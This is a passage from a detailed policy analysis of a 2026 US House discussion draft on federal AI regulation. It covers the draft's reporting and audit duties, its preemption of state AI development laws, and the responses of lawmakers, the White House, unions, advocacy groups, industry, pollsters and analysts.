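| Its frontier AI framework | The public | By January 1, 2028, with a review every year |
| A contract with a licensed auditor, and access to its records, staff and systems | The auditor | By January 1, 2028, then every six months |
| A report on the new model | The public | By the release on March 1 |
| An urgent report, if the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A law enforcement agency | Within 24 hours of discovery |
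| An incident report on the theft | CAISI | By June 20 |
| A response to the auditor's warning, with the auditor's opinion of the planned fixes | CAISI | By June 26 |
| A written account of the fixes it has made | The auditor | By July 10 |
| Any material change to its framework, with reasons | The public | Within 30 days of the change |
| A report on the regular audit | CAISI | By August 14 |
| A written account of the fixes it has made since that audit | The auditor | Within 14 days of sending CAISI the report |

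If the company files its incident report on June 30, ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. CAISI could also order an extra audit because of the theft. But the penalty clause for audits does not list the response due on June 26, so the company might pay nothing for ignoring the auditor's warning. It could keep selling the model throughout.

In New York or Illinois, the company would have to report this theft only if it led to a death or injury, in which case it would have 72 hours to do so. Under the draft, the government would have learned of many more incidents, but usually more slowly.

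A developer with $200 million in revenue would have to provide only the release report and the incident reports. None of the requirements in the table would apply to a developer with $40 million in revenue, even if it had trained the same model.

### What states could no longer regulate

In exchange, the draft barred states and local governments from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the relevant safety or capability thresholds.

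The federal duties applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, but the clause protected developers of every AI model. If a hospital supplier trained a modest model to read X-rays, a state could not have made a law specifically about how it trained or tested that model, and the draft's safety duties would not have applied either. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model counted as a developer, so the clause covered that work too.

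The draft made four exceptions:

- **General laws.** States could still enforce laws that are not specific to AI development, and people could still bring claims under state common law.
- **Deployment and use.** States could regulate what happens once a model is available, including how companies offer AI products and how customers use them.
- **Enforcement of the federal rules.** State attorneys general kept the powers that the draft gave them.
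- **Supporting laws.** States could pass laws to help their officials use those powers, such as rules for handling confidential reports.

Under the draft, a state could have stopped landlords from using AI to screen tenants, because such a law regulates how AI is used, but requiring companies to test new models for dangerous biological knowledge before release would have counted as regulating development, which was not allowed. A law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm is harder to classify, since a company might be able to comply only by retraining its model. Lawyers disagreed about how courts would treat such laws.

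Trahan's office named five state laws that the draft would affect. They were the three frontier safety laws, AB 2013 and part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft offered only voluntary guidelines in place of that requirement.

Trahan's office objected that AB 2013, the training-data law, also covers startups and open-source developers, and said the draft would instead concentrate reporting on frontier developers. But the federal release reports did not have to describe training data, so the largest companies would have been exempt from AB 2013's disclosure requirement along with the startups. The closest substitute was a NIST pilot program to create a template for documenting models and their data, which the draft did not require developers to use.

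The bar on state laws expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, and so did the reporting rules, the audits and CAISI's legal authority. The bar would have applied as soon as the draft became law, but companies had up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI had 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. Until the companies' deadline, California could not have enforced its own framework requirement, and no federal one would have been in force. States would have given up three years of authority over AI development in exchange for about two years of mandatory federal frameworks and audits.

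## How members of Congress and the White House responded in June 2026

The Democrats' own AI commission, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, rejected the draft within hours of its release. Its three co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that they appreciated the bipartisan effort but that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment."

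### The Democratic commission and Ted Lieu

The co-chairs cited months of work with civil society groups, industry, labor and academics, and wrote that many of those organizations agreed that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." They also wrote that they did not support the draft "as it currently stands," which normally means that changes could win someone over. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a text that cannot start a discussion is not worth amending. The co-chairs did not name any provision that they disliked or wanted added, and they did not mention preemption.

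The co-chairs wanted to write the framework themselves. At a press conference on June 9, Lieu said the commission would propose its own "by the end of the year," after building consensus among lawmakers and outside groups, according to the news service The Center Square. Democrats had promised "smart, durable solutions that strengthen innovation and protect the public" when they announced the commission, according to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. In June they had no text to compare with the draft. Their timetable also left almost no chance of a law in the 119th Congress, because a framework published in December would have had only days to pass both chambers.

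Lieu's opposition was probably the most damaging. He was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, which made him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, and he had introduced the American Leadership in AI Act with Obernolte less than six weeks earlier. That bill and the draft both covered AI education, labor market research, shared research resources, fraud committed with AI and support for whistleblowers. DLA Piper also lists Lieu's AI Grand Challenges Act among the bills that went into the draft. Lieu therefore had little reason to object to most of the draft's 269 pages. But his office's summary of the April bill describes voluntary standards and does not mention preemption.

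On June 9 he called it "terrific" that members were working on the subject, but said the draft would not work "because there's a lot of issues it does not cover." He also criticized the sponsors for releasing the draft before they had built consensus, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the legislative news service Legis1. The complaint about missing issues is the weaker of the two. The draft did leave out bias and child safety, but states could mostly still legislate on them because it barred only state laws on the development of models.

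Lieu explained his objection to preemption more clearly on July 15, in an interview that The Hill reported and his office republished as *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). It seemed "a little dangerous to have a ceiling rather than a floor," he said. A ceiling would need a very strong federal standard, and it would have to allow for uncertainty about what AI will look like in two or three years. If a new kind of danger in training appeared a year after the draft became law, California would have to wait for Congress to act or for the bar to expire two years later, whereas a federal floor would let the state pass its own law in the meantime.

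Trahan had set similar terms, refusing to preempt state laws without the strongest possible federal standard. She and Lieu disagreed about whether the draft met that test, and Lieu put more weight on how fast AI was changing.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was also discouraging. On June 3, the day before the draft's release, a reporter asked her whether Congress could pass an AI bill in 2026. "It's June," she answered, according to Semafor. She added that before President Trump's June 2 executive order, "we were willing to talk." Her comments were a bad sign for the draft because its sponsors needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

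### Republicans in the House

Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, objected to preemption itself. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that he called it a "non-starter" in the week after the release, but did not report his reasons. *Chip Roy disagrees with Trump over how to manage future of AI* (Knox, 2026) reported that in September he said Congress, not the president, should take the lead on AI rules, so he does not seem to have opposed federal action on AI as such. Wendler and colleagues noted that Republican lawmakers in conservative states had also condemned preemption and were going ahead with AI laws of their own.

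Other Republicans had reason to make the opposite complaint, that the draft left too many state laws standing. In November 2025, Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," as Jung quotes him. The draft would have set a single standard for developing models but let each state make its own rules for using them. The White House's March framework had pushed for broad preemption and opposed "open-ended liability" for AI companies, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. The draft would still have let people sue under state common law.

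House Republican leaders had endorsed that framework on the day it came out. The House Judiciary Committee (2026) published their joint statement, which called it "a roadmap" for legislation that would give innovators certainty, protect consumers and put children's online safety first. Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairs signed the statement: Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce, Jim Jordan of Judiciary and Brian Babin of Science, Space, and Technology. They do not seem to have complained publicly in June that the draft preempted too little. But a leader who wanted what the White House requested in March would have found the draft too narrow on state laws and too strict on companies.

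Speaker Johnson sounded enthusiastic until the text came out. In March he told a technology conference that the House would "regulate only where we must," according to Speaker Johnson's office (2026). On June 3 he told reporters that Republicans would "get everybody together" on a framework that protected people without over-regulating, and that he was "very optimistic," according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). The following week he said that he had not reviewed the draft and that the House would take up AI legislation "as soon as we are able to build consensus around a package." The Center Square described other Republican leaders as silent or noncommittal.

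The Democratic commission and at least one conservative already opposed the draft, so Johnson's condition gave him an easy reason to wait. He had neither rejected the draft nor promised it a vote.

Guthrie and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, do not appear to have taken a public position on the draft in June. Their earlier statements suggest they would have wanted different things from it. Guthrie had signed the March statement supporting the White House framework, while Pallone had defended state AI laws against the ten-year moratorium. Exactly a year before the draft's release, Pallone said in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) that some states had adopted "basic consumer protections" against harmful uses of AI and that House Republicans were not learning from them.

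Pallone was also a co-chair of the Democratic commission, as was Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee. Both held the role because of their committee posts, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Neither signed the June 4 statement. Pallone may have been keeping his options open, but his absence could also be a formality, since the statement came only from the three co-chairs who ran the commission.

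Guthrie's silence mattered more, because the draft's central provisions would normally need a hearing and a markup in his committee. Legis1 reported shortly after Lieu's press conference that nobody had scheduled a hearing. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that on June 29 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill that Guthrie and Pallone had introduced. The committee's leaders could therefore still move a bipartisan technology bill in an election year, so the election calendar alone does not explain why the draft got no hearing.

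The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or on the House floor because of opposition from members and parts of the industry. The firm suggested treating the draft as a starting point for discussion.

Less controversial parts of the draft advanced. On June 25 the Science Committee approved ten AI bills, including two by Obernolte. One of these, the CREATE AI Act, would set up a national pool of computing resources for researchers, which the draft also included. Obernolte told Politico that he still intended to pursue the whole proposal, but would split it into several bills because it fell under several House committees.

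Splitting the draft weakened its sponsors' leverage with Democrats who liked the research and workforce provisions but disliked preemption. These members had a reason to accept preemption when it was in the same package, but with separate bills they could vote for what they liked and against preemption.

### The White House and Senator Blackburn

The White House did not publicly endorse or reject the draft in the first days after its release. On June 4, Broadband Breakfast wrote that the administration's support was unclear, and Axios reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The draft would impose such requirements through compulsory audits and daily penalties, while Trump had just chosen voluntary testing.

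The White House wanted to override more state AI laws than the draft would have. In its March framework, it asked Congress to override those that impose "undue burdens," according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). That test depends on how much a law costs companies, while the draft's test was whether a law specifically regulated the development of a model. For example, the White House might well consider it an undue burden if a state made employers audit their AI hiring software every month. The draft would have left that rule in place because it governs how employers use AI.

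Four days after the release, it emerged that the White House was working on a different deal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that it was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had forced the 99–1 vote against the moratorium. In exchange for overriding some state AI laws, the White House would support three measures:

- the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act
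- the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses
- requirements for online services to verify users' ages.

Blackburn's spokesperson said the package would not be a "blanket pre-emption" of all laws on AI or child safety. A White House official told Axios only that the administration "continues to proactively engage across government and industry." Axios concluded that the Obernolte–Trahan draft "isn't the likely vehicle" for AI policy in the 119th Congress. The reporters had good grounds for that judgment, since the White House was putting its effort into another bill.

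In return for preemption, Obernolte and Trahan offered audits and incident reports from the companies that build the most powerful models. The package that Axios described instead offered protections for children and performers, with no new safety duties for those companies. That package suited the White House, which disliked strict requirements on AI developers. It also had a chance of winning over Blackburn, whose support Axios considered key to passing any preemption.

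Child safety was the issue that mattered most to Blackburn. Her own framework had strict safeguards for children, while the draft had none. Obernolte's spokesperson said he wanted to protect children through separate legislation and supported passing the White House framework in several bills, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

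The White House's plan also had problems. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that free speech groups objected to it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, but Blackburn wanted the Senate's version of the children's safety rules, and the House passed the KIDS Act instead.

Although the administration doubted the value of writing strict duties into law, it was evidently willing to restrict AI companies case by case. Later in June it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after a report that someone had found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models from the public worldwide. The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new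 GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organizations. The draft's safety duties would not have let the government hold back a model.

### Trahan's reply

Trahan answered the critics on June 9, the same day as Lieu's press conference. She told reporters at the Capitol that the text was open to changes and that Congress needed to act that year, but she would not predict how long a bill would take, Bloomberg Government reported. Her deadline conflicted with Lieu's plan to publish a framework at the end of the year. Changing the text could address his objections to its content, but would not speed up the commission's work.

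The export controls gave Trahan a better argument for acting quickly. She said the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." According to Lau and colleagues, several other lawmakers saw an opening for Congress to take back authority over AI. A bipartisan group of four House members asked the Commerce Department to explain the legal basis for the controls. However, the draft would only partly have fixed the problem Trahan described. It would have given the government a regular source of information about dangerous models, but it does not seem to have limited the export powers the administration had just used.

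### Why the preemption clause was so hard to change

Being open to changes did not help much with preemption, because critics wanted to change the clause in opposite directions. If Obernolte and Trahan had let states set stricter rules for frontier developers, the federal rules would have become a minimum rather than a maximum, which would have met Lieu's main objection. But developers would then have had new federal duties and no relief from state ones, which would have disappointed Republican backers such as Erin Houchin, who wanted to avoid fifty different state laws. The White House would have got the strict requirements it disliked without the preemption it wanted.

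Extending the clause instead to state laws on how companies and customers use AI would have brought the bill closer to Trump's single federal standard. The bill would probably also have lost Trahan, who had insisted that states keep those powers. Without her, it would have had no Democratic lead sponsor, and Roy would have had even more reason to oppose it.

Shortening the bar on state laws might not have been an easy compromise because, according to Wendler and colleagues, its length had already been a major sticking point in the negotiations. Cutting it to one year would have partly addressed Lieu's concern about the speed of AI. But if the federal duties still lasted three years, companies would have got one year of relief from state laws in exchange for about two years of mandatory frameworks and audits. If the duties had also ended after one year, they would have expired just as companies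 had to publish their first frameworks and hire auditors.

The sponsors could also have kept the clause unchanged and strengthened the federal duties, which was Lieu's condition for accepting a ceiling. That would have made them more likely to lose Johnson, who had said he wanted a framework that "does not over-regulate," and it would not have won over Roy, who rejected preemption outright. In the Senate, the sponsors would have needed one more Democrat for each Republican who agreed with Roy, and a stronger standard to attract that Democrat could have driven away another Republican.

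## How unions, consumer groups, safety campaigners, states and industry responded

Most of the unions and advocacy groups that took a public position on the draft in June opposed it, and nearly all of them objected to the bar on state laws. On June 9 Lieu spoke of "intense" pushback from the civil rights, labor and AI safety communities, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026), which named the American Civil Liberties Union among the opponents. Most of these groups wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, whereas members of Congress had wanted to change the preemption clause in opposite directions. Trade associations were friendlier, although one disliked the audits.

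### Unions

Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Sara Nelson, who leads the Association of Flight Attendants, responded to the draft with a "Hard no." In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called it a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies, at the expense of American workers." The AFT said their statement echoed one from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

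Weingarten and Nelson mentioned only the bar on state laws, not the workforce title, which Trahan described to Hendrix as "a labor argument, not a chamber of commerce argument." Besides the layoff notices, that title would have given the Labor Department 90 days to set up a research hub on AI and jobs. It would also have ordered a study of aid for workers displaced by AI, modeled on an existing program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Trahan said Congress needed accurate data before it could change the safety net or the tax code.

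That order is sensible, but the draft offered workers information and a study when unions wanted rules. AI dominated much of the AFL-CIO's national convention in June, where leaders of its 65 affiliated unions called for significant regulation. Its president, Liz Shuler, told Axios that there was "a dearth of leadership" on AI among elected officials (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Union leaders thought both parties' plans fell short.

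Trahan had a better answer to the complaint about state laws, since the draft would have left rules about the use of AI to the states. They could still have restricted how employers use it to hire, monitor or dismiss people, and those are probably the state laws that matter most to most workers. Writers and musicians had a more direct reason to worry, because the draft would have overridden AB 2013, California's training-data law.

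Trahan also told Hendrix that "labor is not a monolith" and that she was talking with "all corners" of it. But eight days after that interview, four of the country's big unions signed a letter asking congressional leaders to reject the draft: the AFT, the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and AFSCME, which represents public employees. The Writers Guild of America West also signed.

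### Consumer and civil rights groups

The consumer group Public Citizen objected to what the draft left out and to how the government would enforce the rest. J.B. Branch, its counsel on AI policy, said the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, deepfakes, AI companions or harm to young people's mental health, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. He was wrong about fraud, because the draft raised the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI, but mostly right about the others. He also said Congress was taking away the states' tools for dealing with such harms, but the draft left states most of those tools.

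His point about enforcement was stronger. He told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce the rules, the draft was "just words on paper." The draft did authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, let it pay technical experts more than usual and give state attorneys general the power to sue. But the money depended on a later vote, and CAISI could not sue companies itself.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away state protections "for nothing in return." Her first claim is accurate for laws on AI development, but her second leaves out the audits and incident reports, which would have applied nationwide. She could more fairly have objected that the federal duties concerned catastrophic risk, so people worried about child safety or consumer protection got little in exchange for any power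 their states lost.

The Consumer Federation of America thought the new system would not work. In the group's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Ben Winters, its director of AI and data privacy, predicted a "weak and convoluted regulatory state." He wanted Congress to take up bipartisan bills that members had already introduced.

Civil rights groups cared most about discrimination. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called it "unacceptable" to leave civil rights out of a federal AI law. She warned that faulty AI systems could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care, or even put them in prison, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

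Trahan replied that the draft expressly preserved state civil rights and anti-discrimination law. Those laws cover much of the problem. If a bank's AI model rejected Black applicants because of their race, a state could still have sued the bank under its lending laws. But the state could not have required the model's developer to test it for racial bias before release, and the draft contained no federal requirement to do so.

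### Can a law separate development from deployment?

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter dated June 18, made the fullest case against the draft. More than 130 groups signed it, including Common Cause, Consumer Action, parents' groups and arts organizations. The list of signers also includes the Minnesota House of Representatives and State Senate, presumably because individual legislators gave them as their employers.

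The groups conceded that parts of the draft were worthwhile, including workforce training, rulemaking power for CAISI on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general. They wanted Congress to pass those parts without preemption. Their main argument was that states could not in practice keep control of deployment if they lost control of development. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company can prevent a model's dangerous behavior only by training the model differently. Filters added afterwards are a weak last defense, and the companies' own safety frameworks treat them that way.
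2. A state rule about what a model may do therefore forces the company to change how it trains the model.
3. The company can then tell a court that the rule regulates development, and that federal law overrides it.
4. Even if the company would lose, a state attorney general with a small budget may decide not to bring the case.

The first two steps are plausible but a little overstated, because a company can also comply by limiting who uses a product or by withdrawing it. On the third step, the draft's text helps the states. The draft barred only laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model and separately protected laws on what happens at or after deployment. A state law against chatbots encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves applies to a product in use, however the company complies.

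Still, courts do sometimes judge a state law by its effect rather than its form. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The ban covered sales, but the Court reasoned that it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a power Congress had reserved to the federal government. An AI company could have argued that a rule about a chatbot's answers was likewise a rule about its training. The analogy is imperfect because the draft expressly protected deployment laws, but it is strong enough to support filing a lawsuit.

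This makes the fourth step the most persuasive. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," the groups wrote. Their evidence that companies would sue was weaker. They said industry was "already running the play" and cited a complaint that California's AB 1064, a child safety bill, would make companies change how they train and evaluate their models. But the complaint came from a post by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about whether the bill was constitutional. The post shows that AI companies could make this argument, but not that they planned to.

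Some of the groups' other claims are wrong or doubtful. They wrote that the preemption language was no narrower than in earlier attempts, but the 2025 moratorium also covered laws on AI systems and automated decisions, which the draft would not have preempted. Their list of threatened state laws included those that require a self-driving car to be able to obey traffic laws before it may operate. The draft would probably not have preempted these either, because they seem to be conditions on using the car.

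Trahan accepted that the line was hard to draw. She told Hendrix that any ambiguity that could override state consumer protection or civil rights law was "a problem I want to fix," and asked critics to show her where the language failed. But she did not accept that the task was impossible, and pointed to laws that already distinguish developers from deployers, such as the European Union's AI Act. That comparison only partly supports her, because the distinction in those laws mostly determines which company owes which duty. A mistake there shifts the burden between companies, whereas under the draft it could have cancelled a state law.

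### Safety campaigners

The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, liked much of the draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the bipartisan approach and the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, Roll Call reported. He also supported the independent auditors and told the Washington Examiner that not having them was the greater risk. But he opposed preemption, saying that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

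The draft came close to meeting this test for the frontier safety laws, because it would have put similar duties in federal law and required more frequent audits than the Illinois law does. It failed for AB 2013 and for any state rule about the development of smaller models, because it put no binding federal rule in their place. Steinhauser added that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, and he wanted them to keep leading.

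The Alliance also signed the June 18 letter, which called preemption the heart of the draft and everything else "wrapping." That is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's support for the audits, published four days earlier. The sponsors had offered safety campaigners much of what they wanted, but the Alliance still did not stay neutral.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had run the advertisements against Trahan before the release, did more than any other safety group to organize the opposition. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop state legislators from responding to new harms as the technology changed quickly. ARI worked with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and others to gather thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great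 American AI*. It also held a press conference with union leaders, civil rights advocates and legal scholars, where Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout said preemption made the bill "illegitimate as a democratic matter."

The best reply to Carson is the draft's sunset clause, under which the bar on state laws would have expired in December 2029 if Congress had passed the draft by the end of 2026. Trahan called this a "forcing function." She wanted to avoid another Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over their users' posts and that Congress never had to revisit. Before the draft's release, Haworth had objected that Congress "has no history of passing comprehensive tech legislation and updating it later."

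The problem Haworth described is real, but with a sunset it works in the states' favor, because they would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. However, the audits and reporting duties would lapse on the same day. Three years is also a long wait if the concern is how fast AI is changing.

### State legislators and attorneys general

In a June 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. State senators Michael Moore, the Massachusetts Democrat who had already clashed with Trahan, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter. The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Vermont had the most signers, with 28, while California had only one, although it had the most laws that the clause could preempt.

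Fewer than 3 percent of the country's nearly 7,400 state legislators signed, but the range of states they represent is more impressive than their number. Ten signers came from South Dakota and five from West Virginia, both solidly Republican states, which made it harder for Republicans in Congress to treat the opposition as a Democratic cause.

The legislators wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections." That is right about most state laws on AI development, though not about the frontier safety laws. The legislators gave good examples, such as laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material. Under the draft, a state could still have prosecuted a developer for possessing child abuse images, because that crime is not specific to AI, but it could not have required AI developers to check their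 training data for such images.

They also predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws its sponsors had not meant it to cover. The civil society groups expressed the same fear two days later. In a third letter, dated June 17 and sent only to Trahan, the Disability Law Center, Common Cause Massachusetts and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible urged her to reconsider preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

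State attorneys general do not seem to have sent Congress a joint letter about the draft. In November 2025, 36 of them signed a letter opposing an earlier attempt at a federal ban on state AI laws. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* lists 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from U.S. territories. The signers argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* from the National Association of Attorneys General.

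The June draft was much narrower and gave those 36 a part in enforcing the federal rules, so it would be a mistake to count them as its opponents.

### Industry

Trade associations' response to the draft was more mixed than Public Citizen suggested when it said that Big Tech was "celebrating" it. Hendrix lists two of them as supporters, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, backed the effort in general and liked the education and workforce provisions, but wanted changes to the parts that mattered most to the draft's Democratic sponsor.

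Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that he said could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. The draft would have sent audit reports to CAISI and to any state attorney general who had signed up for them, so dozens of government offices could have received a company's sensitive information.

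The sponsors had answers to part of this criticism. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue needed an auditor, which excluded most entrepreneurs, and Trahan said she was still considering whether that was the right figure. Companies could redact trade secrets from what they published, and the audit reports were exempt from freedom of information requests. These provisions would not have prevented a leak or theft from a government office. But the audits could hardly have worked without access to confidential records, because an auditor who sees only what a company publishes cannot tell whether it follows its own rules.

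NetChoice objected to the audits and Steinhauser supported them, so the sponsors had little room to compromise. Weakening the audits might have pleased more companies, but the audits were the main thing the draft offered safety campaigners in return for preemption.

Companies do not have to share the positions of their trade associations. Google and Meta have belonged to both NetChoice and the Information Technology Industry Council, which responded differently to the draft. Companies also stood to gain different amounts from it. The largest developers would have faced one set of stricter audits instead of several state safety laws, while smaller developers would have been free of state rules on development and had to file few or no federal reports.

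### What the polls measured

The Tech Oversight Project commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey likely voters in both sponsors' districts. It published the surveys together on the day of the release, in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

| | Obernolte's district (California) | Trahan's district (Massachusetts) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 14–15, 2026 | May 19–20, 2026 |
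| Sample | 866 | 637 |
| Margin of error | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Opposed weakening laws on chatbots | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening them | 53% | 66% |

The wording of the California questions explains much of the response. Public Policy Polling told voters that Obernolte's legislation "would weaken or water down existing California laws" against AI's most dangerous harms, and mentioned massive loss of life and biological and chemical weapons (*California CD 23 Survey Results*, 2026). When then asked whether Congress should weaken those laws or keep them, 56% said keep them, 16% said weaken them and 29% were not sure.

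Pollsters did not tell these voters that federal rules would replace the state ones, or that the federal rules might include outside audits. Voters who wanted the strictest possible regulation of AI would naturally have answered "keep them," and so would voters whose only concern was biological weapons. Given that question, it is surprising that more than four in ten did not choose to keep the state laws.

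Another problem with the chatbot question was that the pollster stated as fact that the draft would weaken laws protecting children from suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis and addiction. The published draft let states regulate chatbots once companies had released them, though the critics' fear of lawsuits gives the question some basis.

The California sample also consisted of likely primary voters, whom the firm reached mostly by text message. In Massachusetts, 51% of respondents were seriously concerned that technology executives who fund Trump's campaign and his new ballroom also support policies Trahan backs. The district elects a Democrat, so feelings about Trump probably account for much of that answer.

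A poll commissioned by a bill's opponents can help them plan advertisements by measuring how voters react to their arguments, but it cannot show what those voters would think after hearing both sides.

An AI company, Anthropic, also sponsored a poll in Trahan's state. For *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), MassINC Polling Group surveyed 1,264 registered voters between June 23 and July 1, while state legislators were considering an AI safety bill. At least 77% supported each of the nine items tested from the bill, including reporting requirements, internal checks and fines. Only 13% thought that AI companies should mostly enforce their own rules. The same caution about sponsors applies here, but the poll suggests that at least one leading developer was still taking state legislation seriously after the draft came out, even though the draft would have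 blocked much of a bill like this one.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which had no stake in the draft, surveyed 1,330 U.S. adults between February 17 and March 20 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, while 8% said too much. The survey's margin of error was 3.5 points.

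Both sides could cite that result, since the sponsors and most of their critics said they wanted more regulation. A question about who should take the lead on regulating AI was more relevant to the dispute, and the answers were less favorable to the critics. The federal government was the choice of 52% of respondents, while 15% chose the states and a third were not sure. Support for the states was 15% among both Democrats and Republicans. But people who want Washington to lead may still want to let states go further, and respondents were not asked whether federal law should stop them.

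## What policy analysts made of the draft and its chances

Some of the analysts who rated the draft most highly did not want Congress to pass it. Steidler (2026), writing for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, called it arguably the most important and consequential step Congress had ever taken on AI. That was generous, since two members had published a text for comment and Congress had not yet acted on it. The Washington Examiner called the draft the best chance so far for significant federal action.

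In an essay first published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft "by far the best federal framework" for frontier AI safety that anyone had made public. But Bullock, who studies the gravest risks from advanced AI, thought it would do more harm than good if it passed as written, because it would override too many state laws.

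### Why federal rules could do more than state ones

Bullock disagrees with some commentators who thought the draft's safety duties would add little because California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws. His first reason is that the federal government needs practice regulating AI. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, it will need serious regulation, and he argues that only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to provide it. An agency cannot build that expertise within months, so he thinks Congress should start now. He credits the policy writer Anton Leicht with making the same point.

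This is a good argument for a federal regulator, but a federal regulator does not require preemption. Congress could give CAISI a larger budget and a staff of specialists without overriding any state laws, which is close to what the groups behind the June 18 letter wanted.

Bullock's second reason is rulemaking, the power of an agency to turn a statute's general duties into detailed, binding rules. His main example is audits. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence," but it does not explicitly authorize any agency to define those phrases. AI safety auditing is too new for them to mean much on their own.

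The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. One firm might want three months of access to the developer's systems and the option to demand changes, while another might read the developer's documents and sign off in a week. The developer has a reason to hire the second firm, so the first must relax its methods or lose business. Bullock expects this competition to produce rubber-stamp audits in Illinois, with little to deter them except the chance that a developer later loses a lawsuit.

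Companies would have chosen their own auditors under the draft too, so the same pressure would have existed. But CAISI would have had to write rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' funding and the minimum content of an audit, and it could have taken away a careless auditor's license. Financial auditing in the United States works similarly. Public companies pay the accountants who check their books, and since 2002 a federally supervised board has inspected those accountants to catch bad audits, though some still happen.

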